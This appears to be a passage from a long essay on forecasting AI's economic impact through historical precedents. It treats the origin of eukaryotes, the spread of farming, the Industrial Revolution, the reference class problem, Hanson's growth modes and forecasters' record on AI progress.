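Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, found that the eukaryotic cell took more than a billion years to evolve, although it involved a merger between an archaeon and a bacterium, which might suggest a single sudden event.

Kay and colleagues used a molecular clock. Mutations build up in DNA over time, so the number of differences between two species, checked against fossils of known age, indicates when their ancestors split. No living species preserves a halfway stage between simple cells and eukaryotes, so this method alone can date only the start and end of the process. To date the steps in between, they used 135 families of genes that were accidentally duplicated along the way. The two copies of a gene drift apart much as two species do, and many of these copies now have separate functions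 in the cell. The date of the duplication is the earliest possible date for the new function.

| Event | Billion years ago |
|---|---|
| The host's line splits from its closest known archaeal relatives | 3.05 to 2.79 |
| The mitochondrion's line splits from its closest known bacterial relatives | 2.37 to 2.13 |
| The merger is under way | About 2.2 |
| The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes | 1.80 to 1.67 |

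About 85% of the duplications in genes inherited from the archaeal host came before the merger. On this account, the host already had an internal skeleton, internal membranes and the beginnings of a nucleus when it acquired the bacterium. The common ancestor of today's eukaryotes lived 400 to 500 million years after that.

These dates are less firm than their narrow ranges suggest. The first date marks the split from the closest relatives known so far, so finding a closer relative would shorten the estimated length of the process. Estimates from different molecular clocks also vary widely. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* (2025) lists dates for the last common ancestor from 2.39 to 0.95 billion years ago.

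Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, objects more specifically that a burst of rapid change may have looked like a long stretch of time on the clock. The bacterium had evolved alongside oxygen, but the archaeon had not. Once the bacterium lived inside it, reactive by-products of oxygen would have damaged the host's DNA, causing many mutations and favouring any change that repaired or offset the damage. Host genes would have diverged quickly, so a clock would date their duplications much too early. Speijer adds that if complex cells did exist for so long without mitochondria, they seem to have left no descendants that never had them. The closest archaeal relatives of complex cells grown in laboratories have no internal compartments.

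Speijer allows that the order of events may still be right, and acknowledges that most researchers in the field think a complex host came first. But the objection concerns the duration, which is what a forecaster wants to know. Finding an archaeon with a nucleus would be strong evidence against the objection. Until then, slow assembly is better supported than fast assembly, but it isn't certain.

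Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025) call the same transition abrupt in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*. They compared average gene and protein lengths in 6,519 species. In bacteria and archaea, average protein length increases with average gene length. Once the average gene passes about 1,500 DNA letters, proteins stop getting longer, and the extra length is mainly sequences that do not code for protein and can help regulate genes. The share of these sequences rises steeply from close to zero once the average gene passes that threshold.

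This change is abrupt relative to gene length, which grew very slowly. Muro and colleagues fitted a growth rate of about 0.1% per million years, at which gene length doubles roughly every 690 million years. Their result is therefore compatible with a slow assembly, and anyone who cites it as evidence of a sudden event has misread the horizontal axis as time.

Eukaryotes also diversified slowly. Sandin, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes*, built family trees from about 76,000 genetic types, many of them known only from DNA in environmental samples. They estimate that the last common ancestor lived about 1.78 billion years ago and that the main groups arose between about 1.6 and 1.1 billion years ago, whereas Kay and colleagues fit those groups into the first 300 million years. The dates depend heavily on which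 fossils are used. When Sandin and colleagues added one disputed fossil, which may be a red alga, the common ancestor moved back by almost 300 million years.

### Multicellular bodies

Simple multicellular life seems to evolve easily. Okasha counts at least sixteen independent origins, and a laboratory experiment also produced simple multicellular clusters. In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues reported growing single-celled yeast in tubes and repeatedly keeping the cells that sank fastest. Within two months, snowflake-shaped clusters had taken over the cultures, because cells that stayed attached after dividing sank faster. This may have been easier for yeast because its ancestors probably included multicellular fungi. The clusters also had nothing like an animal's tissues.

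The fossils are consistent with an early first step. Sandin and colleagues cite simple multicellular organisms from about 1.64 billion years ago, less than 150 million years after their date for the common ancestor of eukaryotes. The earliest fossils that researchers commonly place in a living group of red algae are about 1.05 billion years old, and green algae appear about 100 million years later. Animals became common in the fossil record only about 550 million years ago.

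The first simple multicellular fossils therefore predate the spread of animals by about 1.1 billion years. Gaps in the record could change this figure, but hardly enough to make the delay short. A forecaster who uses multicellularity as a precedent has to say whether the relevant event is the evolution of simple multicellular life, which happened very quickly in the yeast, or the spread of animals, which came about a billion years later.

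### Language and modern behaviour

Proposed dates for the origin of language range from about 40,000 to about 500,000 years ago. Some archaeologists arrived at the late date because art and other cultural objects became much more common around then, which they attributed to a late genetic change that produced language. *What is human language, when did it evolve* points out that this evidence comes mainly from Europe. People had already dispersed from Africa by around 70,000 years ago, so a language capacity that evolved later would have had to spread to populations that were already far apart. Since every human group has language, the capacity is probably at least as old as our common ancestors, who lived 150,000 to 200,000 years ago.

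The archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000) against a sudden change in human behaviour, because bone tools, pigments, fishing and long-distance exchange appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution in Europe. These practices also appeared at different times and in different places, which suggests that modern behaviour developed piece by piece.

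More recent work also mostly favours early dates. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* that the capacity for language existed by 135,000 years ago. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, reject the idea that language arose from a single sudden mutation. They argue from genetics, fossils and archaeology that Neandertals had something like modern speech, which would make it about half a million years old.

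However, the sceptics have a point about behaviour. *The mystery of language evolution* notes that stone tools improved only sporadically for more than two million years, and that modern-looking symbolic objects appeared well after the first anatomically modern humans. The earliest traces of our species in Africa look remarkably archaic.

Both sides could be right, since people may have had the capacity for language long before they used it to accumulate culture. But arguments from shared ancestry show only the latest date by which the capacity had evolved, not whether it took a thousand years to evolve or a million. Hanson's growth series is too sparse to settle this, with only three population figures for the whole period before farming, so nobody can say with any confidence how sudden this transition was.

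### Farming and the radiocarbon record

Farming matters more to the economic argument, because it accounts for one of only two changes between growth modes. The crops changed slowly. Wild cereals scatter their grain when ripe, and archaeobotanists such as Dorian Fuller have found that the domesticated trait of holding grain until harvest took about two thousand years or more to become standard in the Near East.

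A slow start could still have led to a sharp rise in population growth. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) tested this with radiocarbon dates. Archaeologists can date charcoal, bone and seeds because radioactive carbon decays at a known rate after an organism dies. Larger populations leave more of this material behind, so Zahid and colleagues added up 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, corrected for the loss of older material, and used the total in each period as a measure of relative population.

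They found that foragers there grew by 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at the same rate, within the margin of error. A population growing at this rate doubles about every ln 2 ÷ 0.00041 years, or roughly 1,700 years. That is very different from the forager figure in Hanson's model:

| Population | Growth per year | Doubling time |
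|---|---|---|
| Foragers in Hanson's growth-mode model | 0.0003% | 224,000 years |
| Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado | 0.041% | 1,700 years |
| Farmers in Hanson's growth-mode model | 0.076% | 909 years |

If the Wyoming foragers are the right comparison, farming made growth less than twice as fast, rather than 250 times as fast as in Hanson's model. The smaller speed-up would shorten a 15-year doubling time to about eight years, not to weeks.

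Hanson's model is partly defensible because its forager figure is an average over two million years, and growth of 0.04% cannot have lasted nearly that long. Zahid and colleagues calculate that if the population had always grown at this rate to reach about a billion in 1800, it would have been only a few individuals around 50,000 years ago. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point. But the people of Wyoming and Colorado reached the faster rate without farming. Zahid and colleagues suggest that the global climate or human biology controlled the rate. If so, forecasters cannot attribute all of the speed-up to farming.

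The timing also supports Hanson a little. Farming becomes dominant in his model only in 4856 BC, and the growth estimate for Wyoming and Colorado ends around 4000 BC, so the two periods hardly overlap. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* similarly finds that farming's potential for explosive growth is hard to detect until the middle of the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago. Until then, both foragers and farmers were slowly moving towards diets richer in plants. However, the population estimates that Zahid and colleagues used as a check show growth of only 0.03 to 0.05% a year on each continent from 12,000 to 2,000 years ago. Hanson's farming mode should have raised the rate for several thousand of those years.

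Comparing Europe before and after farming is a more direct test of what farming did there than comparing Europe with Wyoming. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* makes this comparison, using the share of young people in cemeteries as a sign of the birth rate. It finds that forager numbers were roughly stationary over the long term, and other studies of this kind report an increase after farming arrived, although the cemetery data have wide error margins. In North America, by contrast, the radiocarbon series that Zahid and colleagues cite shows no lasting change in growth when farming begins.

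Farming could have transformed daily life without much changing long-run population growth. Cemetery evidence suggests that women had about two more children each after the switch to farming. According to Zahid and colleagues, an increase from 4.11 to 4.15 births per woman would have been enough to double growth from 0.04% to 0.08% a year. Two extra births with no extra deaths would have made the population grow far faster than that. If the growth rates estimated from radiocarbon dates are right, either the rise in births was brief or deaths rose almost as much.

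### Booms and busts

Growth was much less steady over shorter periods. *Holocene fluctuations in human population demonstrate repeated links to food production* (Bevan, Colledge and colleagues, 2017) compiles more than 30,000 dates from Britain and Ireland. When cereal farming arrived, between about 4000 and 3850 BC, the number of dates grew by more than 1% a year, fast enough to double in less than 70 years. Bevan and colleagues think that higher birth rates alone cannot explain this growth and that part of it must reflect farmers migrating from the continent.

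After the early boom, the count fell between about 3500 and 3000 BC and did not reach a new peak until about 2000 BC. It fell again after 1000 BC and in the late Middle Ages. Bevan and colleagues found the same early boom and decline in all four regions of Britain and Ireland that they compared. They attribute the declines mainly to spells of colder, wetter and stormier weather, though farmers may also have overused their land.

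*Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports a similar pattern elsewhere in Europe. In most regions, the population boomed after the first farmers arrived, then declined within a few hundred years. Pollen provides evidence that doesn't depend on counting radiocarbon dates. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) finds that forest grew back in the Paris Basin between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it would if people had abandoned fields and pastures.

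The pattern is not universal. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* finds no steep fall after the early rise in Central Europe and southern Scandinavia. Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, looked for declines worldwide. They report preliminary evidence of declines in several separate regions, but not everywhere, and the declines vary a lot in size and timing. They conclude that busts depend on local conditions and are not an inherent part of early farming.

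The arrival of farming was therefore sudden in some places, where population could double within a lifetime. Over several thousand years, population declines cancelled much of this growth.

### What radiocarbon counts measure

All of this depends on whether the number of radiocarbon dates follows the number of people. Bevan and colleagues found a dip in the Roman period that is probably false for England and Wales, because archaeologists there usually date Roman sites by coins and pottery and need radiocarbon less. But the late medieval decline they found matches the known losses from famine and the Black Death.

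How people lived can also distort the count. *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* explains that large settlements do not always produce more dates than small ones. Researchers often group dates from the same site so that a well-funded excavation does not dominate the total, but this treats a village and a single farmstead as equal. If families move together into villages, the count can fall even though the population hasn't changed. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* adds that the method does not make clear what event each dated sample represents, so it is unclear what researchers are counting.

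In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) report that most of the recent foraging populations they compared grew by 1 to 2% a year. Tax records suggest that Sámi hunter populations in northern Norway and Finland grew by 1 to 3% a year in good periods during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. At 1%, a hundred people would become billions in under 2,000 years, so forager populations must have repeatedly grown and collapsed. The Sámi records contain several crashes, some linked to war and others to a shortage of game.

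Tallavaara and Jørgensen then tested whether radiocarbon could detect such swings. They simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it, and added realistic dating errors. The resulting curve showed almost none of the swings but followed the long-term average, which in the simulation depended on how much food the land provided.

This result weakens any attempt to infer birth rates from the 0.04% figure. It matters less for the comparison with Hanson's model, which also concerns long-term averages. But it suggests another explanation for the match between Wyoming and Europe. Forager numbers may have risen because a better climate supplied more wild food, in which case they would have stopped rising when the climate stopped improving. Farmers could increase their food supply themselves by clearing land and improving crops. The two populations could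 therefore have grown equally fast for a time, even though only the farmers had a way to keep growing.

### Garfinkel's audit of the population figures

Economists who model the past 12,000 years mostly use published estimates of world population. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traced these estimates to their sources and compared them with archaeological datasets that, as far as he knew, no economist had analysed. He reports that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC, which cover almost the entire spread of farming, appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Tallavaara and Jørgensen similarly complain that the prehistoric sections of global reconstructions usually rest on assumption. The continental estimates that Zahid and colleagues used are therefore also a weaker check than they appear.

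Garfinkel finds that the best-founded datasets are at least weakly in tension with a continuous acceleration. In a reply, Christiano accepted that the population figure for AD 1 could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and that even a factor of 1.5 would matter. Suppose estimates show population growing 2.5-fold between AD 1 and 1500, a doubling about every 1,140 years. If the true population in AD 1 was 1.5 times the estimate, the doubling time becomes about 2,040 years. This error alone could account for an apparent acceleration since prehistory.

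Christiano is not persuaded that the archaeological data favour separate jumps. A break between two steady rates fits each regional series well enough, but the date of the break and the event it goes with differ from region to region. He thinks random variation around a continuous trend would look much the same. He also distrusts radiocarbon counts for periods when people were changing how they lived and what they made, such as the arrival of farming.

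The audit leaves no reliable figures before 1500. Without them, Roodman and Kremer lose much of their evidence for a continuous acceleration, and Hanson loses the evidence that farming began a new growth mode with a doubling time of 909 years.

### The Industrial Revolution

The evidence for the industrial transition is far better, and even Garfinkel is confident that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But it rose more gradually than the word "revolution" suggests.

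*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity in this period, because when plague killed workers, the survivors had more land each and earned more even if production methods hadn't improved. After allowing for this, the paper finds no productivity growth before 1600. Productivity growth then averaged about 2% per decade until 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. At those rates, productivity would double in about 350 years and 140 years. Growth therefore began well before steam-powered factories, and took two centuries to speed up noticeably.

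Economic historians have also lowered their estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts reduced the estimate of British output growth between 1801 and 1831 from about 3% a year to about 2%. Earlier estimates had given too much weight to cotton and other fast-growing industries, which were still a small part of the economy.

### Relative speed

The transition to industry was fast relative to the period before it. It took two to five centuries, depending on whether we look at England or the world, and followed thousands of years of farming. The transition to farming was also a fast change in how people lived, since even a few thousand years is short compared with two million years of foraging. It is much less clear whether farming changed long-run growth as quickly.

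The eukaryotic cell was probably slow even by this generous measure. Muro and colleagues use a date of about 3.6 billion years ago for the last common ancestor of all life. If that date is right, the cell's assembly took 1.1 billion years, longer than the time between that ancestor and the start of assembly. Multicellularity began easily but took about a billion years to produce abundant animals, and language can't be dated well enough to judge how sudden it was.

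The two economic transitions don't closely resemble each other either. In Hanson's model, the change to farming took about 2,400 years, or 0.12% of the foraging era. The change to industry took about 430 years, or 6% of the farming era, which makes it about fifty times slower relative to the length of the preceding era. A forecaster who scales the next transition to the length of the industrial era will therefore get very different answers depending on which precedent they use, and only the industrial one has good data.

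## Choosing the comparison class, and how little a few cases can show

The transitions to farming and to industry differed greatly in length relative to the eras before them, so a forecaster who wants a precedent for AI has to choose between them or combine them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different records, and we can't tell from the records alone which class to use.

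An insurer, for example, might want to know the chance that a 60-year-old woman will live to 85. Suppose she smokes, runs marathons and has two parents in their nineties. Each of these facts puts her in a group with a different death rate. The insurer could look only at people who fit all three descriptions, but there might be too few to estimate a rate. For AI, the closest class would be earlier arrivals of transformative AI, and there have been none.

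Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. It is often thought to trouble only frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens within a class. Surveys of AI researchers fit Hájek's argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the gap exists because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but different wordings of a single definition can also move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

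*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, such as a bank assessing thousands of loans. These methods can't solve it for a single case, such as forecasting transformative AI.

### Four classes that could include AI

AI fits several classes reasonably well, and they lead to very different forecasts:

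| Class | Record | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth modes | Two accelerations since the foraging era, each by a factor of roughly 50 or more | World output doubles within weeks or months |
| Major evolutionary transitions | Changes that took up to a billion years or more, with effects from slight to enormous | No growth rate, and possibly a very slow change |
| General-purpose technologies | Electricity and computers spread while American income per person grew at a steady rate | Growth continues at about its present rate |
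| Predictions of a new world | A long series of failures | No upheaval |

As described earlier, there are few growth modes, and biologists disagree about what counts as a major evolutionary transition. General-purpose technologies, which many industries use, are the most familiar comparison. Roodman estimates that American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, doubling about every 41 years, and calls this steadiness remarkable. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that period without a lasting rise in the growth rate. They may still have mattered a great deal, because without them growth might have slowed as the gains from steam ran out. AI could likewise be essential to future growth without changing the growth rate.

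The fourth class comes from a LessWrong user called taw, whom Yudkowsky answers in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Taw grouped belief in a coming technological singularity with other beliefs in a new world, good or evil, and gave such beliefs a success rate of 0%. Von Foerster's doomsday would be a recent failure of this kind. But even an unbroken run of failures leaves some chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, puts the chance that the next case succeeds at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures, or about 1% after 100. Membership in this class also depends on hindsight. Someone in 1700 who expected machines to transform human life would have been right, but we would now remember that person as farsighted instead of counting the belief as a success for this class.

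An average of the four forecasts still depends on how the classes are drawn. Equal weighting gives half the weight to two classes that imply no acceleration. Merging those two, or splitting the growth modes into separate classes for farming and industry, would change the average even though the history is the same.

### The case for outside views

Outside views became popular because they correct a common mistake. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, the members privately estimated that they would need another one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert rated the team slightly below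 average, although his own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took eight more years, and schools never used it.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologist with whom he named the inside and outside views, concluded that people planning a project think about the steps they can foresee, but many of the delays come from events they can't, such as illness, divorce or trouble with officials. The completion times of past projects already include such delays. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, found that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

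The same mistake appears in business. McKinsey Quarterly describes a group that forecast a return of about 50% on an investment, then found that this was more than double what similar investments had earned. The American Planning Association now recommends this kind of comparison for non-routine projects, alongside traditional forecasts, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of the textbook forecast a fluke. He says the record of a class supplies only a baseline, which the forecaster should then adjust for what is known about the case, and that the baseline is useful only "if the reference class is properly chosen". McKinsey Quarterly says the class may contain five cases or 500, and that choosing it is partly an art.

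This evidence supports outside views on AI less than it appears to. The textbook team erred in a predictable direction, since people tend to be optimistic about their own plans. Most people who forecast AI's effect on the economy aren't planning a project, and no comparable body of results shows which way they err when they take an inside view.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Hanson extended the lesson to growth modes. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson warned that people rely too much on inside views because doing so shows off inside knowledge, and he told readers to expect excuses for treating the next shift as an exception. Yudkowsky replied that students' past homework predicts their next homework because both come from much the same process, like drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. Predicting from past cases works when the new case differs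 from them no more than they differ from one another.

Without that condition, he argued, people play "reference class tennis", answering each proposed class with another. He offered his own class of huge changes in how optimisation works. Its two earlier members are the origin of life and the point at which human design began to do what only evolution had done before, and it implies that anyone who expects things to go on as before will be far too cautious. Afterwards, people could say that AI had resembled the origin of life if it improved itself explosively, farming if the world economy accelerated instead, or the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel if nothing happened, but none of these comparisons would have helped anyone beforehand.

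Yudkowsky's earlier dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*, explains why such disputes don't end. Its Plato argues that life must come from death, as waking comes from sleep. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't light again. Neither can show that his comparison is the right one. People who argue about how something works can at least make testable claims. Engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon with no earlier landings to average, because they understood the parts. But the dialogue ends with Plato's reply that two people who argue about mechanisms may only be agreeing on folly.

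Readers of the dialogue criticized both sides. One objected to the suggestion that research on social transitions is no better than Plato's analogy. Another compared Hanson's forecast to predicting the shoe size of the next Miss World from the last four winners, after measuring other women from the winners' countries and skipping a year. The comparison applies poorly to the economic data, because output and population have causes in common, unlike the winners' shoe sizes. It applies better to Hanson's use of substitute measures, because most of his early output figures come from population estimates and his first growth mode is based on brain size.

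Hanson replied that it was unfair to say he treated the growth record as the end of the discussion. He said he had spent far more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments, and that his replies had gone well beyond projecting another jump from past ones. He thinks inside and outside views differ in degree. Outside views use familiar categories close to the surface of things, while inside views use more abstract categories and longer chains of inference. He therefore asked how well anyone's forecasts using the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving" had done. The question is fair, and a poor forecasting record for growth modes wouldn't show that those concepts do better.

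### When a comparison is only an analogy

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the term “outside view” but not to forecasting from reference classes. He had heard people use the term for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The others gained credibility from experiments that had tested something else. He recommends naming the actual method, and he calls a comparison an analogy when there are few cases or the similarities are weak.

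A critical review below the post objects that people misuse many good words, and that asking a speaker to be more specific would be enough. Another commenter keeps the distinction, using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from causes, but agrees that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view made the argument sound stronger than it was. Whichever terms we use, Kokotajlo is right about the main point, which is that outside views would work much better if we had seen AI take off many times. He was replying to someone who had told him that we must use outside views because nobody has seen it happen, and he called that reasoning backwards.

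Hanson's modes pass Yudkowsky's test because they vary so much. In Hanson's preferred model, farming replaced foraging abruptly, while industry took over so gradually that its transition is still under way. AI could differ from each of these transitions by no more than they differ from each other. But a class this varied supports only a vague forecast, and it's possible to calculate how vague.

### The range that Hanson's cases support

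Hanson used each past speed-up as a sample forecast of the next one. A prediction interval also treats the next speed-up as a draw from the same distribution, but allows for values that haven't yet occurred. If the speed-ups, measured in doublings of the growth rate, follow a normal distribution, the interval is:

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of past cases and *s* is their standard deviation. The multiplier *t* is larger for small samples because they give less reliable estimates of the spread. For a 90% interval, which should contain the next value nine times in ten, *t* is 1.64 with unlimited data, 2.35 with four cases, 2.92 with three and 6.31 with two.

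The three speed-ups in Hanson's preferred model are 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2. Their mean is 7.47 and their standard deviation is 0.38, so the interval is 7.47 ± 1.28, or from 6.19 to 8.74 doublings. Growth would become between 73 and 430 times as fast. Other ways of selecting the cases give much wider ranges:

| Past cases | Speed-ups, in doublings | 90% interval for the next change | Resulting doubling time |
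|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred model, including brains | 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 73 to 430 times faster | 5 days to a month |
| Preferred model, economic shifts only | 7.9, 7.2 | 13 to 2,700 times faster | 21 hours to 6 months |
| Sum of four exponentials | 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 5 times slower to 7,500 times faster | 18 hours to 75 years |
| Economic shifts only, with industry doubling every 19 years | 7.9, 5.6 | 60 times slower to 700,000 times faster | 14 minutes to 1,200 years |

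The top row is favorable to Hanson's forecast. Its range is wider than his own of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, but it still implies a very large change. Leaving out animal brains makes the range far wider, although even at its slow end the economy grows about fourfold a year, well above the threshold for explosive growth.

The third row uses the model that fits Hanson's data almost as well as his preferred one, and its range includes a slowdown. The bottom row replaces the 6.3-year doubling time, which the world economy has never reached, with the 19 years observed between 2000 and 2019. With that change, two cases support practically no forecast.

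With only two cases, the interval extends about five and a half times the gap between them on either side of the mean, so it can look narrow merely because the two numbers happened to be close together.

### What the intervals assume

All four ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the past speed-ups as exact and independent. In fact they are uncertain, and both economic speed-ups depend on farming's doubling time, so an error that lowers one raises the other. If farmers doubled their numbers every 1,818 years instead of every 909, the two speed-ups would be 6.9 and 8.2, and the interval would run from 1.4 to about 26,000 times faster. An error of that size is plausible, since a mistake in the population of AD 1 alone could nearly double an estimated doubling time.

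The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the cases for their similarity. Hanson later put a genome mode before brains, which gives a further speed-up of only 4.1 doublings. Adding that value to the three in the top row widens the range to between 4 and 2,200 times faster. It is hard to think of a reason to include brains that would clearly exclude genomes.

The normal distribution is a further guess, and three or four values are too few to test it. Every interval also depends on the assumption that another shift will come and will be of the same kind as the earlier ones, so none of the intervals is evidence about whether AI will cause it.

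Roodman's continuous model uses every step between one output figure and the next instead of counting transitions, which gives him many more observations. But they all come from a single world history, and he found in his tests that the errors cluster in time. The standard error of 0.05 on his main estimate shows how precisely the data determine a curve of the chosen shape, but not whether output will keep following that shape.

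### Milestones that seem to accelerate

Lists of milestones appear to offer a larger sample. Roodman traces the idea to François Meyer, who in 1947 dated four upswings in human development to 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 40% as long as the one before. If the pattern continued, the next upswing would come around 2014 and the gaps would shrink to nothing around 2190. Meyer explained the acceleration with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, an explanation Roodman calls pseudoscientific.

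The regularity depends on the dates Meyer chose. If the second upswing were the start of the Near Eastern Iron Age, around 1200 BC, the gaps would be 3,300, 2,300 and 650 years, which do not shrink by a steady ratio.

The longer list that Modis compiled and Kurzweil popularised has many more entries, but critics of such lists raise a problem that extra entries don't cure. People know more about recent events and divide them more finely, and this alone can make history appear to accelerate. Suppose that important events have always happened at the same rate, and that a compiler includes an event from *t* years ago with a probability proportional to 1/*t*. The expected number of entries between *a* and *b* years ago is then *k* × ln(*b*/*a*), where *k* is a constant. Every tenfold stretch of time therefore gets the same number of entries, for example three:

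| Years before the compiler wrote | Entries | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 3 | 30 years |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | 300 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3,000 years |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | 30,000 years |

The gaps between listed events shrink tenfold at each step towards the present, although events never became more frequent. A curve fitted to the rate implied by these gaps would reach infinity at the moment the compiler was writing. The curves for the two lists that Korotayev analysed reach infinity in 2027 and 2029, within a few decades of when the lists were compiled. A bias towards recent events would produce roughly this result, but so would a real acceleration that happened to peak in our time.

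Combining lists by different people doesn't help if those people all share the same perspective. The eukaryotic cell usually gets a single entry, although Kay and colleagues date its assembly to a period of more than a billion years. Someone who divided that period as finely as the twentieth century could list many entries for it. A fair test would need a rule, fixed in advance, for how large a change must be to count, and evidence good enough to apply the rule equally to every period.

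This objection mostly doesn't apply to growth modes, because a growth rate doesn't depend on how many events somebody lists. However, a different kind of selection can still affect them.

### Counting the changes that left growth alone

Hanson defines a growth mode by its success in speeding up the whole economy. He writes that the world economy has seen thousands of large changes, but only a handful were fundamental. Parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, but they almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them. His paper gives the example of computer hardware, whose power had doubled every year or two for decades without making the world economy grow at a similar pace.

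Every member of Hanson's class sped up growth, because changes that failed to do so were left out. A forecaster can use the class to get some idea of how large a shift might be if AI causes one, but not how likely AI is to cause one. Estimating that likelihood requires a class that includes the failures, and the forecaster must again choose how broad to make it. The success rate is 10% if farming and industry are two successes among 20 inventions as important as writing, iron and printing, but 0.1% if they are two among 2,000 large changes.

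Hanson's argument that machines could replace most human labour would justify a much higher probability for AI, but it is an inside view and doesn't come from either success rate.

Estimates based on how often shifts have occurred are equally unstable. Growth has clearly accelerated twice in the past 10,000 years. If the chance of a shift is the same every year, the probability of at least one more in the next century is about 2%. If the count begins two million years ago, with the first foragers, the probability is 0.01%. Another option is to assume that the chance is the same for each doubling of economic output. Hanson's article gives about 26 doublings across the three eras, with two shifts among them. If output doubles every 19 years, the next century would contain about five more doublings, and the probability would be about a third.

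These figures all come from the same two events. The last figure is easiest to defend if larger economies find new growth modes more easily, as Hanson suggests and as the theory of population and ideas implies. Someone who prefers it has therefore accepted an explanation of why growth accelerates, and it would be better to debate that explanation directly.

### How forecasters have done on AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

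| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32%, by Todd, who was more bullish than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23%, by Todd, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours, by most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
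| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion, by superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054, the median of over 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |

Todd attributes many of his own misses to how he weighed two trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the new pace and the old one. Giving weight to the longer record, as advocates of outside views recommend, made these forecasts worse. But the recent trend was also a record of past cases, and extending it would have worked well. The forecasters had to choose a comparison class, and many gave too much weight to the slower trend.

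This is good evidence that cautious forecasters can miss a rapid change in AI, but it provides little evidence about growth modes. The questions concerned test scores and sales over a year or two. Superforecasters also combine several methods, so their errors don't isolate the effect of using reference classes. Nor are the misses independent. Faster progress than expected would push most of the answers in the same direction, so five bad forecasts may provide little more evidence than one.

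Most of the cautious forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Of the questions they forecast, this is the closest to Hanson's. Every comparison class allows for that result, since even Hanson's own example of a transition begins with a change no larger than an ordinary yearly fluctuation.

Sarma and colleagues report that the field of forecasting advanced AI lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against. The shortage is worst for forecasts based on growth modes, because nobody can score Hanson's central prediction until a new mode arrives or most of a century passes without one.

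## Hard steps and the bias of being here to look back

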